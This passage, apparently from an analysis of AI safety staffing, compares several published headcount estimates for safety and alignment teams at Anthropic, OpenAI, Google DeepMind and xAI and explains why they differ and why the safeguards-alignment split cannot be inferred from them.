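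For Anthropic, the estimates of 40 and 119 differ partly because they were made at different times. The company had just under 2,000 employees in September 2025 and perhaps 3,200 in March 2026. If its technical safety teams grew at the same rate, McAleese's 40 would have become about 66, which accounts for a third of the difference. Most of the other 53 people probably come from Glass.ai's broader search, which also covered security staff, temporary fellows and people working on users' mental health. McAleese's original estimate may also have been too low, as his readers suspected.

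Growth explains very little of the difference between the estimates of 15 and 200 at OpenAI, because they are only eight months apart. The definition of safety staff matters much more. Kolter's figure includes people who write the rules for models, build guardrails and carry out investigations, few of whom McAleese would have counted.

But 15 is probably too low even for technical research. In December 2025 OpenAI named seven subteams and projects in this area, including mechanistic interpretability, alignment evaluations and work against scheming. A total of 15 people would mean about two for each. Some people may work on several projects, but an estimate based on published research would miss anyone whose work OpenAI hadn't published.

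The 650 figure for OpenAI can't be explained in the same way, because the wiki gives no method or definition of who was counted. It would be about 14% of a workforce of 4,500. The number isn't absurd, since a count that included account reviewers and security engineers might reach it. The figure of 265 for Anthropic isn't absurd either, since Anthropic has said that 119 is too low. Either figure could be roughly right by luck, but there is no way to check.

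The estimates for Google DeepMind agree most closely. McAleese's estimate of 30 matches the bottom of Rohin Shah's range, probably because both focused on the same research teams. But McAleese made his estimate 13 months later. If the team had grown by 39% in that time, as it did in 2023, Shah's range would have risen to roughly 42 to 70. So the reader who thought the team had more than 40 people was probably closer than McAleese.

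### What the estimates can show about the balance

None of these tallies gives separate staff numbers for safeguards and alignment at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. McAleese separates technical work from governance and puts each organisation in a single research category: "interpretability" for Anthropic, "LLM safety" for OpenAI and miscellaneous technical research for Google DeepMind. The miscellaneous category includes both safeguards work (jailbreak research) and alignment work (research on supervising very capable models).

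Subtracting one tally from another gives almost no evidence of the missing split between safeguards and alignment staff. For example, taking McAleese's 40 technical researchers at Anthropic as the alignment staff and subtracting them from Glass.ai's 119 leaves 79 people for safeguards, about twice as many as for alignment. But if the 40 had grown to 66 by March 2026, only 53 people would be left, and alignment would be the larger group. The 40 may also include researchers who study jailbreaks, while the remainder includes security staff who belong in neither group.

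The Future of Life Institute's survey comes closest to asking for the split between misuse safeguards and alignment research, but xAI was the only company to give separate numbers for its teams. In July 2025, it reported one person on product safety and three "AI safety engineers". The three engineers did both fundamental research and work on jailbreak prevention and classifiers, so xAI had one to four people on safeguards, depending on how one counts them.

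Glass.ai could probably produce a better estimate than any of these, since it has already collected data on individuals. It could sort them into safeguards, alignment, dual-purpose and other work, and publish the rules it used. Many would be hard to place, especially those whose profiles list only "member of technical staff", but the size of that unclassified group would at least show how uncertain the ratio is.
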